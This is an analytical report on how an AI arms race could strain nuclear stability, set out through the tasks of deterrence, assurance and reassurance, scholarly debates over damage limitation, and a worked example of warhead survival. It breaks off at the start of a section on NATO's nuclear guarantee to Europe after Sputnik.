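# Deterrence, Assurance and Reassurance: How an AI Arms Race Could Strain Nuclear Stability

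## Three tasks of a nuclear force: deterrence, assurance and reassurance

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that outweighs anything the attacker could gain. Every nuclear-armed state practises it to protect itself. A state that has promised to defend allies must also persuade them that it will keep its promise and will not drag them into a war they do not want, which is called assurance. It must also persuade its rivals that it will not attack or disarm them so long as they show restraint, which is called reassurance. The United States, with guarantees to dozens of countries, is the main example of a state that attempts all three at once.

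An arms race in artificial intelligence (AI) is a worry because AI may change how easily one state can attack another's nuclear forces or shield itself from them. If it does, a step that helps with one of the three tasks may undermine another.

Suppose a state builds an AI system that locates a rival's missile submarines from sonar, satellite and other sensor data. These submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. The state's own public may feel safer, since the navy could now destroy many of the weapons that threaten their cities before the rival fires them. An ally may feel safer too, because a protector with less to fear from retaliation has less reason to stay out of the ally's war. Or the ally may worry that its protector will be quicker to start a conflict on the ally's soil. The rival's leaders have the clearest reason for alarm, because they were counting on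 those submarines to survive an attack. If they can no longer count on that, they have reason to build more weapons, hide them better or, in a crisis, fire before they lose them. Whether AI can locate submarines this way is a separate and hard question.

### Stability and the weapons that bear on it

Nuclear stability, often called "strategic stability", is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Crisis stability concerns the hours or days of a confrontation, when leaders who expect their arsenal to survive an attack have less reason to strike first. Arms-race stability concerns spending decisions over years, when a government that trusts its existing force feels less need to enlarge it. One can improve while the other worsens. A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may build hundreds more,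 which would weaken arms-race stability but might make the state calmer in the next crisis.

Both halves depend on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. The American analyst Albert Wohlstetter made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an essay that the historian Linda Risso, in *Deterrence & Reassurance* (2022), describes as highly influential in Washington. John Loosbrock, an editor who reprinted the essay, summarized it as a rule that a state should judge its deterrent by what it would have left after an attack. Once two rivals both have such a force, neither can win an all-out nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin reports in *Beyond Deterrence* that theorists reached a consensus on this and concluded that weapons and plans for winning such a war are pointless, expensive and dangerous.

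Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Damage limitation is the broader aim of reducing the harm those weapons could do, by destroying them before launch or intercepting them in flight. According to van Hooft's *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), US leaders have pursued damage limitation through counterforce targeting, missile defence and plans to disrupt the other side's nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders.

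Their reason, on this account, was extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on an ally rather than on oneself. Rivals can see that a government defending its own territory has everything at stake. In a war over an ally, the stakes are existential for the ally, and probably for the aggressor, but not for the guarantor. A guarantor vulnerable to devastating retaliation may therefore seem unlikely to act. Damage limitation is one remedy. Van Hooft also names stationing thousands of troops on allied soil, so that the guarantor is in the war from the start, and fielding conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons, so that leaders have options other than surrender or suicidal escalation.

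All these measures run into the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Even defences that protect cities from missiles arouse suspicion, because they would also weaken an enemy's retaliation after a first strike. That makes the offence-defence balance, or how easily an attacker can overcome a defender, harder to judge than in conventional war, where fortifications usually serve only to defend.

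### What each audience has to believe

*Extended Deterrence and Allied Assurance* (Anderson, Larsen and Holdorf, 2013), a study from the US Air Force's Institute for National Security Studies, uses colours for countries to distinguish the concepts. Central deterrence is Blue deterring Red from attacking Blue. Extended deterrence is Blue deterring Red from attacking a third country, Green. Assurance is whatever Blue does to convince Green that it is safe. Extended deterrence and assurance share the goal of keeping Green unharmed, but they have different audiences. Extended deterrence is aimed at Red and can work even if Green is indifferent or doesn't know that Blue is protecting it, while assurance works only if Green is convinced.

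Deterrence can rest on punishment (Red expects unbearable costs) or on denial (Red expects the attack to fail). Either way, Red has to believe that Blue has both the means and the will. Red also needs a reason to hold back, which a threat does not provide if Red expects to suffer anyway. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that a deterrent threat carries an implicit promise that the adversary will not suffer if it refrains, and a 2006 Pentagon document on deterrence operations likewise tells planners to convince an adversary that restraint will bring an acceptable outcome. Deterrence therefore already includes some reassurance, even before a state adopts reassurance as a separate aim.

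| Task | Audience | What the audience must believe | What could convince it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Rivals | An attack on the state or its allies would cost more than it gained, or would fail | Forces that can survive and strike back; defences; a record of keeping commitments |
| Assurance | Allies | The protector will come to their defence and will not pull them into a war they do not want | Troops on their soil; treaties; a say in planning; steady public statements |
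| Reassurance | Rivals | If they show restraint, the state will not attack or disarm them | Limits on weapons that could destroy their second-strike force; inspections; pledges that would be costly to break |

Assurance has two parts because allies fear both abandonment, in which the protector stays out of their war, and entrapment, in which it pulls them into its own. *The Problem of Extended Deterrence in NATO* (1991) describes allies as swinging between these fears. Decoupling is a more specific form of the fear of abandonment, in which allies suspect that the protector's security has become separate from theirs, so that it could stay out of their war unharmed.

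An ally that stops believing in its protector's guarantee can do a good deal of damage. Anderson and colleagues recount that when the Nixon administration withdrew a division of ground troops from South Korea, the government in Seoul began exploring its own nuclear weapons programme, which it dropped after US pressure and fresh promises. New Zealand, by contrast, wanted less of an American military presence. Its Labour government, elected in 1984 on a pledge to make the country nuclear-free, wanted to keep its defence ties with the United States but would not admit warships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. US policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that any ship carried them. In 1985 the Reagan administration declared that its guarantees to New Zealand no longer applied, and New Zealand's navy could not visit American ports again for 26 years. Because allies differ in how much American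 military presence they want, no single approach will assure them all.

Reassurance is perhaps the hardest of the three to support with evidence. A rival has to judge intentions, which can change with an election, so it tends to look at capabilities instead. Chinese officials have long asked the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but van Hooft reports that US allies find such a promise unacceptable.

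A state must also persuade its own citizens, because if it loses their consent it cannot carry out any of the three tasks for long. Luebkemeier (2025), writing for the German institute SWP, sets three conditions for a nuclear commitment: the adversary must find it credible, the partner must find it comforting, and the state that issues it must find it tolerable. On this reading, NATO has at times found it harder to balance the second and third conditions than to meet the first.

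### Two words that authors swap

Writers disagree on which of the two words, "assurance" or "reassurance", applies to allies and which to adversaries. In an essay of the early 1980s, the British historian Michael Howard contrasted deterrence with "reassurance", by which he meant convincing the public at home and in allied countries that fighting, or preparing to fight, is worthwhile. According to Risso, Howard compared it to what a child needs from its parents or an invalid from a doctor. Much European writing still uses the word in this sense. Overhaus (2019), in *A Matter of Credibility*, defines conventional reassurance as non-nuclear pledges to allies. Defense Priorities, however, uses "assurance" for the promise to an adversary. A Carnegie Endowment panel notice uses "assuring" and "reassuring" allies interchangeably within two sentences.

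Official American usage is more settled. Anderson and colleagues reserve "assurance" for allies, and Stover, in a US Air Force journal, objects to treating the assurance of allies as an appendage of deterrence. Gavin describes the United States as assuring allies and reassuring adversaries, though he also writes at one point of "assuring adversaries". From here on, this report uses "assurance" for allies and "reassurance" for rivals, even where a source uses a different word.

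### Gavin's eight missions

Gavin makes the fullest attempt to put the three tasks together. He begins by arguing that if the United States scrapped all its strategic nuclear forces tomorrow, it would be no more likely to be invaded, because it has two oceans, weak neighbours and overwhelming conventional power. He thinks the same was true fifty years earlier. Yet no other state has been so determined to build large numbers of weapons, pair them with the most sophisticated delivery systems and adopt such aggressive strategies for their use. Standard deterrence theory, which is about preventing conquest, cannot explain this.

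His answer is that the United States has wanted its nuclear weapons to do much more. He calls the result "multiple and interactive deterrence, assurance, and reassurance" and lists eight missions. Most of them sort by the verb he gives them:

- **Deterrence.** Deter attacks on the homeland and on allies, however distant; deter allies from acquiring nuclear forces of their own; deter neutral countries from doing the same.
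- **Assurance.** Convince allies that the United States will neither abandon them nor pull them into an unwanted conflict; convince neutral countries that the world is safe enough for them to do without the bomb.
- **Reassurance.** Show adversaries that Washington will restrain its allies; show adversaries and neutrals that American forces are not meant for a first strike, even while the United States seeks nuclear primacy, a superiority that stops short of the power to disarm.

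The eighth mission, to compete with an adversary and potentially defeat it without war, fits none of the three tasks. Gavin writes that the United States at various times believed it had technological and economic advantages, and that it used them to build sophisticated weapons that put pressure on its rival, even when those weapons threatened stability. Of the missions on the list, this one is the closest Cold War parallel to an AI arms race.

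In two of the missions, Gavin deliberately stretches the term "deterrence" to cover neutral countries and even allies. He argues that historians and strategists have wrongly separated nuclear strategy from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since American officials treated the two as parts of one policy. A guarantee to West Germany or Japan, for example, also gave that country a reason not to build a bomb. Gavin holds that several of the goals are in tension, so officials have had to keep adjusting the balance among them.

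He also holds that the story is uniquely American. He writes that all but one of the other nuclear-armed states seem to have acquired their weapons largely or solely to prevent invasion and conquest. Even the Soviet Union, whose arsenal was at times as large as the American one, was chiefly concerned with avoiding invasion and more often than not copied American decisions. So most nuclear states took on only deterrence, and mostly on their own behalf. That may be changing, as President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence", which van Hooft describes as involving exercises with several allies. A French government that carries out this policy will also have to think about assurance.

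Gavin offers the framework as a rough aid to thinking and concedes that it leaves out bureaucratic and domestic politics, and that some American policies contradict it. Another weakness is that an official with eight missions to choose from can justify almost any weapon, so the list is better for classifying American behaviour than for predicting it.

### Healey's percentages

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, put numbers on the gap between deterring rivals and assuring allies. Anderson and colleagues trace the remark to his part in long debates within NATO, where the European members kept asking for more American forces than US officials thought they needed to deter Moscow. Five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, Healey concluded, but it took 95 per cent "to reassure the Europeans". (This is the older sense of the word;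 he meant assurance.)

The figures are a politician's shorthand, not measurements, and the remark circulates in more than one wording, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation gives an attacker a great deal to lose, while an ally whose survival depends on someone else's promise wants something close to certainty. In *Policy Roundtable*, Gavin makes the compatible point that deterring a nuclear attack on the United States would take a far smaller arsenal than any administration has asked for, and that the rest comes from the effort to protect allies, keep them confident and keep them non-nuclear.

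Santoro and Glosserman (2016) argued in *Healey is Wrong* that the gap had reversed. Allies had come to trust American promises, they wrote, but doubted that Russia, China and North Korea did. They quoted a Japanese participant in a strategy discussion who was sure the United States would retaliate for a North Korean attack but took little comfort from it: "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." This is a good objection because it shows that an ally can believe in retaliation and still not feel safe. But events since then have weakened their claim about allied trust. Ten years later, Van Hooft describes European, East Asian and Gulf allies as deeply rattled by American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, and by a war against Iran that Washington began without notifying them.

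Healey's remark does not imply that an anxious ally needs more weapons. In Arms Control Wonk's *Deterrence and Reassurance* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis complained that conference speakers were citing "Howard's Dictum" to draw that conclusion and defend keeping a nuclear-armed cruise missile for Japan's sake. Howard had argued nearly the reverse. He said that missiles Washington thought necessary for deterrence were frightening the Europeans they were supposed to protect, and his remedy was mainly political.

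All such judgements rest on thin evidence. Nobody can observe an attack that deterrence prevented, and Gavin calls all these goals "almost impossible to observe or measure". Allies' confidence is easier to study than rivals' restraint because allied governments complain in public, but a government that wants more American troops has a motive to sound worried.

### The AI arms race and the present setting

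The phrase "AI arms race" is disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to consider competition in AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy and not a specific weapon, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. Here the phrase covers both the adoption of AI for military purposes, such as finding targets, intercepting missiles and advising commanders, and the competition to build the most capable general systems. The second could contribute to the first, especially if it leads to advanced AI, meaning AI at or beyond expert human level across most intellectual work, including research.

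It is uncertain how fast a lead in general AI systems would become a military lead. Perry World House, a global-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries gain less from inventing a technology than from working it into their training, doctrine and routines, and that they do this slowly. If so, rivals would have some years to adapt. They might also respond long before any system was deployed, since governments plan against what they expect an opponent to have.

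They would be responding with few agreed limits in place. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House names two main obstacles to extending it, Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal is large enough now that China is expanding its own. The institute also doubts that arms control designed for the Cold War's two large nuclear powers can be adapted for today's three. In May 2026, the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed closing document, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

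## Why doing more for one task can undo another

Suppose a protector has promised to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival, even if that means fighting a nuclear war. The argument that the protector's three tasks conflict has five steps.

1. While the rival can destroy the protector's cities, the ally and the rival both have reason to doubt the promise.
2. If the protector can limit that damage, it has less to lose by acting, and the promise becomes more believable.
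3. The means of limiting damage, counterforce strikes and missile defence, also threaten the rival's second-strike force.
4. The rival cannot tell whether the protector wants these means for protection or for a first strike, so it responds.
5. The response makes the protector's cities vulnerable again, with more weapons in existence and a greater chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use.

The argument is decades older than AI. But AI might make damage limitation work against arsenals that used to be out of reach, or it might only persuade a rival that it could.

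### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real arsenal. The number of the rival's warheads that reach the protector's territory is

warheads that arrive = N × (1 − k) × (1 − d)

where N is the number of warheads the rival has, k is the share that the protector destroys before launch, and d is the share of the remainder that it intercepts in flight.

| Stage | N | k | d | Arrive if the protector strikes first | Arrive if the rival launches first (k = 0) |
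|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Protector improves its forces | 100 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 20 |
| Rival enlarges its arsenal | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 10 | 200 |

At the starting point the protector's strike destroys 80 warheads, its defences stop 10 of the other 20, and 10 arrive. The ally concludes that keeping the promise could cost its protector ten cities, and wonders whether any president would pay that. The rival concludes that its deterrent works. It has good grounds for thinking so. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history", a line quoted by Glaser and Fetter (2016) in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can meaningfully limit the damage it would suffer.)

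The protector then improves its targeting and its defences. Five of the rival's warheads now survive and one arrives, so the ally has better grounds for believing the promise. The rival can retaliate with only a tenth as many warheads as before, and it cannot know whether the next improvement will remove the rest. Its planners will also notice that k is above zero only if the protector strikes first. The ally's new confidence therefore depends on the protector's readiness to strike first, which is what the rival fears most.

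The rival now needs 1,000 warheads to get ten through the protector's improved forces. Once it has them, the ally's original doubts return, and the rival has its deterrent back with an arsenal ten times the size. The protector is worse off than before, because if the rival launches first, 200 warheads get through the protector's defences, up from 50.

Building 900 warheads takes years, so a rival in a hurry can instead plan to launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report an incoming attack. It would then land 20 of its original 100 warheads, twice as many as it could count on before the protector improved anything. This costs far less than a bigger arsenal, but the rival would have only a few minutes to decide and would have to rely on its sensors being accurate.

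Small changes in k have large effects near the top of its range. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut the survivors fivefold again, and the rival would need 5,000 warheads to restore the original ten. Neither government knows the true figure. The rival's planners have reason to assume a high one, because they could lose their whole deterrent by guessing too low, while the protector's leaders would want to be nearly certain of the figure before acting on it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If a president would not, a rival may arm itself against a capability that its owner would never dare to use.

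An average of one arriving warhead can also describe very different outcomes. If each of the 100 warheads had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none arrived and a 26 per cent chance that two or more did. But warheads travel in groups, so they tend to survive or be destroyed together. If the same 100 are on five submarines carrying 20 each, the protector might have a three-in-four chance of sinking all five and a one-in-four chance of missing exactly one. On average, it still destroys 95 per cent of the warheads and one still arrives, but the actual result is either no explosions or about four. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, pointed out on the same podcast that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one escape would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

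Glaser and Fetter made an estimate of this kind for China that included missiles failing on launch. They judged that about 25 mobile missiles would survive an American strike in a severe crisis and that 20 of these would launch successfully. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of a hit, about ten warheads would arrive. If China also used decoys and attacked the tracking radars, the vast majority of the 20 would arrive. China has enlarged its arsenal since then, so the method is now more useful than the figures.

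### Whether vulnerability makes a promise doubtful

The opening step assumes that a protector with exposed cities will look unreliable. But the deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, as Winter-Levy summarizes their view, thought the outcome of a nuclear confrontation depends mainly on the "balance of nerves", or which side cares more about the issue and will run the greater risk of escalation. The size of each side's arsenal and economy matters less. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times larger than Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters that Russian leaders care about enough.

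If that is right, a vulnerable protector can still make a believable promise as long as it plainly cares about the ally. Most American analysts, for example, consider Japan's defence a vital interest, according to Glaser and Fetter, and in a large war China would almost certainly attack the American forces stationed there. The United States would therefore be in the fight whether or not its own cities were safe.

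The replies came in an exchange of letters, *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, by Green, Long and colleagues (2017). Brendan Green and Austin Long accept that confrontations are competitions in risk-taking, but add that Cold War theorists thought one state might tolerate more risk than another either because it had more at stake or because it had a nuclear advantage. A state that would emerge from an all-out war as "a functioning, if brutalized, society" can risk pushing harder than one that would not. In a separate letter, Matthew Kroenig cites his own research to argue that nuclear superiority shifts the balance of resolve even when both sides could retaliate. He also writes that no nuclear-armed state has ever issued a militarized threat to force a concession from a state with a superior arsenal.

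Kroenig's historical claim looks too strong. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued an ultimatum to the Western powers to leave West Berlin, at a time when the American arsenal was much larger. The ultimatum could be seen as defensive, and Gavin argues that in the Berlin crisis it was open to interpretation who was trying to change the status quo and who was trying to preserve it. But if threats are that hard to classify, counting them can't settle very much.

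In their reply, Glaser and Fetter accept that very different degrees of vulnerability can affect bargaining, but they dispute how large the effect is while the United States remains exposed to devastating retaliation. The argument's first step therefore holds in a modest form: a protector's vulnerability weakens its promise to defend others, especially where its stake is smallest. Taiwan is the obvious example, since Glaser and Fetter regard it as important to the United States but well short of vital, whereas Chinese leaders consider it part of their homeland.

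### How much belief damage limitation buys

Glaser and Fetter agree that damage limitation should help a guarantee to an ally more than it helps to deter an attack on the protector itself, but they think the improvement is small. Their main reason is that limiting damage is different from deterring. A leader deciding whether to enter a dangerous confrontation compares retaliation with staying out, and the loss of a single city is probably prohibitive. A leader who already expects an all-out attack is choosing between a very bad outcome and a worse one, and may have good reason to prefer losing ten cities to losing a hundred. Damage limitation can therefore be very valuable to the second leader and still do almost nothing to make the first one bolder.

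Glaser and Fetter illustrate this with a memorandum to President Johnson from his defence secretary, Clark Clifford. Clifford wrote that if the United States could cut its own deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million American lives but not at the risk of 120 million. It is hard to think of anything. An ally that reasons the same way would take little comfort from such a reduction in its protector's losses.

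They also argue that other factors support the guarantee. Japan lies across the sea from China, and Japanese and American conventional forces should be able to deny China a quick victory. For much of the Cold War, the United States kept its commitment to Western Europe credible without being able to limit damage. It did so by stationing troops and nuclear weapons there, integrating its forces with those of its allies and planning limited nuclear strikes. Since Japan faces a much milder threat than West Germany did, Glaser and Fetter expect similar measures to be enough, without American nuclear weapons in Japan.

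Glaser and Fetter count damage limitation as meaningful only if it keeps damage below a threshold, which they put somewhere between ten medium-yield warheads on ten cities and an attack that would kill about a fifth of the American population. Kroenig objects that there is no such threshold. He argues that any reduction is valuable because any president would want to save as many people as possible, and that denying this means treating millions of lives as politically irrelevant. Glaser and Fetter reply that the benefit must be multiplied by the very low probability of all-out war and weighed against a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars a decade. They add that trying to limit damage would itself make war more likely. Kroenig is plainly right that saving lives is good. But an ally wants to know whether its protector will act, and the protector's ability to save more of its own people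 in the worst case is only indirect evidence of that.

Green and Long have the stronger reply. They argue that the capability can work without being reliable, since the rival "need only believe" that its opponent has some chance of limiting the damage and is therefore readier to gamble when desperate. They also think Glaser and Fetter put too much weight on conventional forces. If China starts a confrontation despite an unfavourable conventional balance, it will be because its leaders believe a vital interest is at stake, and the United States might then have to make nuclear threats. Glaser and Fetter concede that a rival's belief is enough, but answer that uncertainty about whether the capability works should also reduce its deterrent value.

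The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press defended counterforce on related grounds in their 2009 essay *The Nukes We Need*. They considered an opponent who is losing a conventional war and makes nuclear threats to stop it. A US president could hardly respond by destroying the opponent's cities, since that would invite the destruction of American ones, but a strike that removed the opponent's remaining weapons might be the least bad choice. This is the best case for counterforce, but it applies most clearly to opponents with small arsenals, where the strike might succeed. A strike against a larger arsenal faces the same problem of surviving weapons.

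If Glaser and Fetter are right about leaders' fear of losing even one city, the ally's confidence should rise late, as the number of arriving warheads approaches zero. The rival will probably become alarmed much earlier, because its planners worry about where the trend leads. A protector that stopped partway would then have done most of the damage to reassurance while gaining little assurance. Green and Long would dispute this, because they think a partial capability already changes behaviour.

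### Whether protection must threaten the rival

The third step would fail if a protector could limit damage to itself and still leave its rival a force the rival considers adequate. Kroenig proposes that the United States do this by accepting that China will always have some ability to retaliate, while keeping a larger arsenal and whatever damage limitation it can. He says that Chinese participants in unofficial talks welcomed the idea because it would assure China of a secure second strike, which he thinks is all its leaders want.

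In the worked example, the same k and d determine how safe the protector is and how much retaliation the rival has left, so if the rival is satisfied with ten arriving warheads, the protector must accept that ten could hit it. Kroenig's arrangement can reassure China to the extent that it leaves American cities exposed, and to the same extent it does little to support the American promise to Japan. It might still appeal to both governments as a compromise, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it, because sensors that find half of a missile force may later find all of it.

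Damage limitation may alarm a rival even if it would fail. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* argues that enough Chinese and Russian weapons would survive a pre-emptive strike that it would not meaningfully reduce the harm to the United States, and proposes that Washington stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and enemy leaders. If this is correct, China's and Russia's second-strike forces are safe. But a rival must act on its own estimate, and a government that sees its opponent spend heavily on hunting its missiles will probably not assume that the effort would fail.

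### Threats that need a promise

A more basic objection starts from the promise in every deterrent threat that the other side will be safe if it holds back. Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* that if a rival stops believing this promise and expects an attack anyway, it has a stronger incentive to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner.

If Schelling is right, a protector cannot simply give up reassurance to gain deterrence, which makes the five-step argument more serious. Convincing a rival that it will be disarmed whatever it does weakens the protector's deterrence as well as its reassurance, and makes its ally less safe.

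Threats and promises can still compete in practice. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise not to punish less believable. "Assurance" here means a promise to an opponent. He reports that by various counts American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time. He also finds that US national security strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as such promises. But his case studies concern South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, which outsiders were pressing to give up nuclear programmes, and that is harder than deterrence. Schelling notes that under a deterrent threat, every day the rival stays back and nobody shoots is evidence that the promise holds. A protector that deploys something new can lose that benefit, because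 the quiet years were evidence about its old forces.

The rival's difficulty in reading intentions is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) showed in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that it eases when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Glaser and Fetter argue that damage limitation sends an especially bad signal, suggesting hostile motives, because the United States has a less threatening alternative. It could keep a full range of retaliatory options without trying to weaken China's ability to retaliate. They say the additions that would alarm Beijing most are satellites and other sensors for tracking mobile missiles, a national defence against Chinese missiles, and large numbers of fast conventional strike weapons.

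Green and Long doubt that restraint would help. They cite THAAD, an American system for intercepting missiles late in flight. They say it poses no technical threat to China's strategic nuclear forces, yet Beijing still drew negative conclusions about American intentions. Many sensors that could find missile launchers also have other uses, so the United States would buy them anyway and China would suspect the worst. Glaser and Fetter expressly left this point unanswered in their reply. The THAAD case shows that Chinese leaders are suspicious of ambiguous equipment, but not that it would alarm them as much as a system built to hunt their missiles. That comparison matters for deciding whether restraint is worthwhile.

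Much also depends on what the rival wants. If it arms out of fear, reassurance may slow it down. If it arms to expand, the protector's restraint may look like weakness, and heavy spending may usefully show how much the protector values its allies. Glaser and Fetter acknowledge that whether it is wise to compete to show resolve depends partly on judgements about China's motives.

### Whether the rival can catch up, and at what risk

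The last step assumes that a rival will succeed in restoring its deterrent. Green and Long accuse Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move" for ending their analysis at the rival's countermeasure, as though nobody could counter it in turn. If China builds decoy missile launchers, the United States can look for subtle differences between the decoys and real ones. Mobile launchers must communicate, refuel and rest, and each of these gives the United States a chance to find them.

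Some of the measures that make an arsenal harder to disarm also make it harder for leaders to control. Giving field commanders the authority to fire lets a country retaliate if its capital is destroyed, but it also means more people could fire without permission. Authoritarian governments may fear that risk more than a foreign strike. Soviet leaders hated the idea of delegating launch authority, and their procedures required at least three members of the high command to authorize a launch and two generals to produce parts of the code. Glaser and Fetter acknowledge that the Soviet Union failed to operate its forces in the ways needed for them to survive an attack.

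They answer that China can compete with the United States on a scale the Soviet Union never could, because it is increasingly wealthy and technologically advanced. They expect it to do whatever it judges necessary. Neither side can prove its forecast. But a rival with money and time has several ways to increase the number of arriving warheads and needs only some of them to work, while the protector has to keep k and d high against all of them at once.

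The danger can grow during the competition, whoever wins it. A 2015 RAND study, which Glaser and Fetter cite, estimated that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive an American strike in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72 if they were on high alert. China would therefore have good reason to raise its alert in a crisis. The United States would then have reason to strike before China finished, and might read the alert itself as preparation for an attack. Glaser and Fetter think it extremely unlikely that Washington would strike early in a crisis for this reason alone, but they worry that a series of such moves could make an early strike more likely. These decisions depend on what each side believes, so the danger can exist even when the protector's capability is imaginary.

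Glaser and Fetter argue that damage limitation adds little to deterrence, because China would already fear American limited strikes in return for its own. They also argue that damage limitation could push China into using nuclear weapons early. Green and Long find these claims contradictory, since a China that feared American limited strikes so much would be unlikely to start exchanging them. Glaser and Fetter reply that "likely deterred" leaves room for exceptions. In a war over something it valued enough, China might use a few weapons to make the United States stop, and the threat to those weapons would hurry the decision. The reply works, but it means the added danger is confined to wars that are already going very badly.

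Some strategists welcome some of this danger. If leaders were sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, they might be readier to start one, a problem called the stability-instability paradox. Pressure to escalate would then protect the ally by deterring a conventional attack. Glaser and Fetter answer that a large war may grow out of a small clash that nobody expected to grow. The pressure cannot deter such a clash, but it would still make the resulting war more likely to turn nuclear.

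### Other ways the tasks collide

The protector can also undermine one task without doing anything that affects the rival's missiles. The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described a state in an alliance as trying to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. What helps with one relationship tends to hurt the other. A firm, explicit commitment gives the state leverage over its opponent, while a vague one gives it leverage over its ally, which has to behave well to be sure of support. The state can't easily send each a different message, because diplomatic messages leak.

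Reassuring a rival can therefore frighten an ally. Snyder's example is Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in the decade before 1914. Grey understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were making Germany feel encircled, but he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to reassure Germany. Snyder thought the Cold War superpowers had an easier time because the West Europeans' security interests tied them to the United States whatever it said to Moscow. If allies today have other choices, such as a French guarantee or their own nuclear weapons, the protector's position is closer to Grey's. Snyder acknowledges a weakness in the example, which is that historians have suggested Germany wanted the war, in which case conciliation might have achieved nothing.

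Success in limiting damage can also worry an ally, because a protector whose cities are safe may look freer to leave. The formula counts only the warheads that reach the protector. Glaser and Fetter note that even when the United States could have destroyed most of China's long-range missiles, China had mobile weapons able to hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam that would have been much harder to find. Japan could thus have remained exposed while the American mainland became safer. An ally might conclude that its protector can now fight for it at less risk, or that its protector can now safely stay out. The formula supports the first view, since a protector with exposed cities has even more reason to stay out. The second view depends on whether the ally thinks its protector's commitment was based on shared danger or on something more durable. An ally that already distrusts its protector will find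 the second view easy to believe.

A strategy that depends on striking before the rival can launch can increase an ally's fear of entrapment. It requires the protector to decide early, perhaps before the ally has given up on a settlement, and it may draw fire onto the ally's territory. Some of the radars that would help American interceptors pick out Chinese warheads are in Japan, and Glaser and Fetter judged that China would have good prospects of destroying such forward-based radars with conventional weapons. To help protect American cities, Japan would then be hosting one of the first targets in a war.

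Protectors also fear that a firmer guarantee will embolden an ally to take risks. The evidence for this is weaker than the prominence of the fear suggests. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States went to war for an ally or partner that a US commitment had emboldened to act aggressively. Washington had allied with states it considered risky, but it attached conditions to try to limit the danger. RAND does find cases in which the United States was drawn in partly by concern for its reputation. When China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958, the United States had deliberately kept its commitment vague so that Taiwan's government could not drag it into a war. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* argues that the crisis shows the limits of ambiguity,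 because leaders may still join a fight for fear that staying out would damage their credibility.

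## The nuclear guarantee to Europe, 1957 to 1987

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed the United States to help defend Western Europe, where the Soviet Union had the larger conventional forces. The United States compensated by threatening nuclear retaliation. Through most of the 1950s that threat put few Americans at risk, because the Soviet Union had few means of striking back at American territory. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

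The nuclear guarantee to Europe is a good case for examining whether a protector's tasks of deterrence, assurance and reassurance conflict, because few guarantees have lasted as long or left as many open records.

### Sputnik and the sharing of weapons

NATO's heads of government met in Paris two months after Sputnik. Their communiqué, *International Situation*, announced that the alliance would store nuclear warheads in Europe and put intermediate-range ballistic missiles at the disposal of its supreme commander, who is always an American officer. It also offered Moscow a meeting of foreign ministers if disarmament talks stayed deadlocked. Italy and Turkey later accepted American Jupiter missiles. Allied crews trained to operate many of the new weapons, while American officers kept custody of the warheads.

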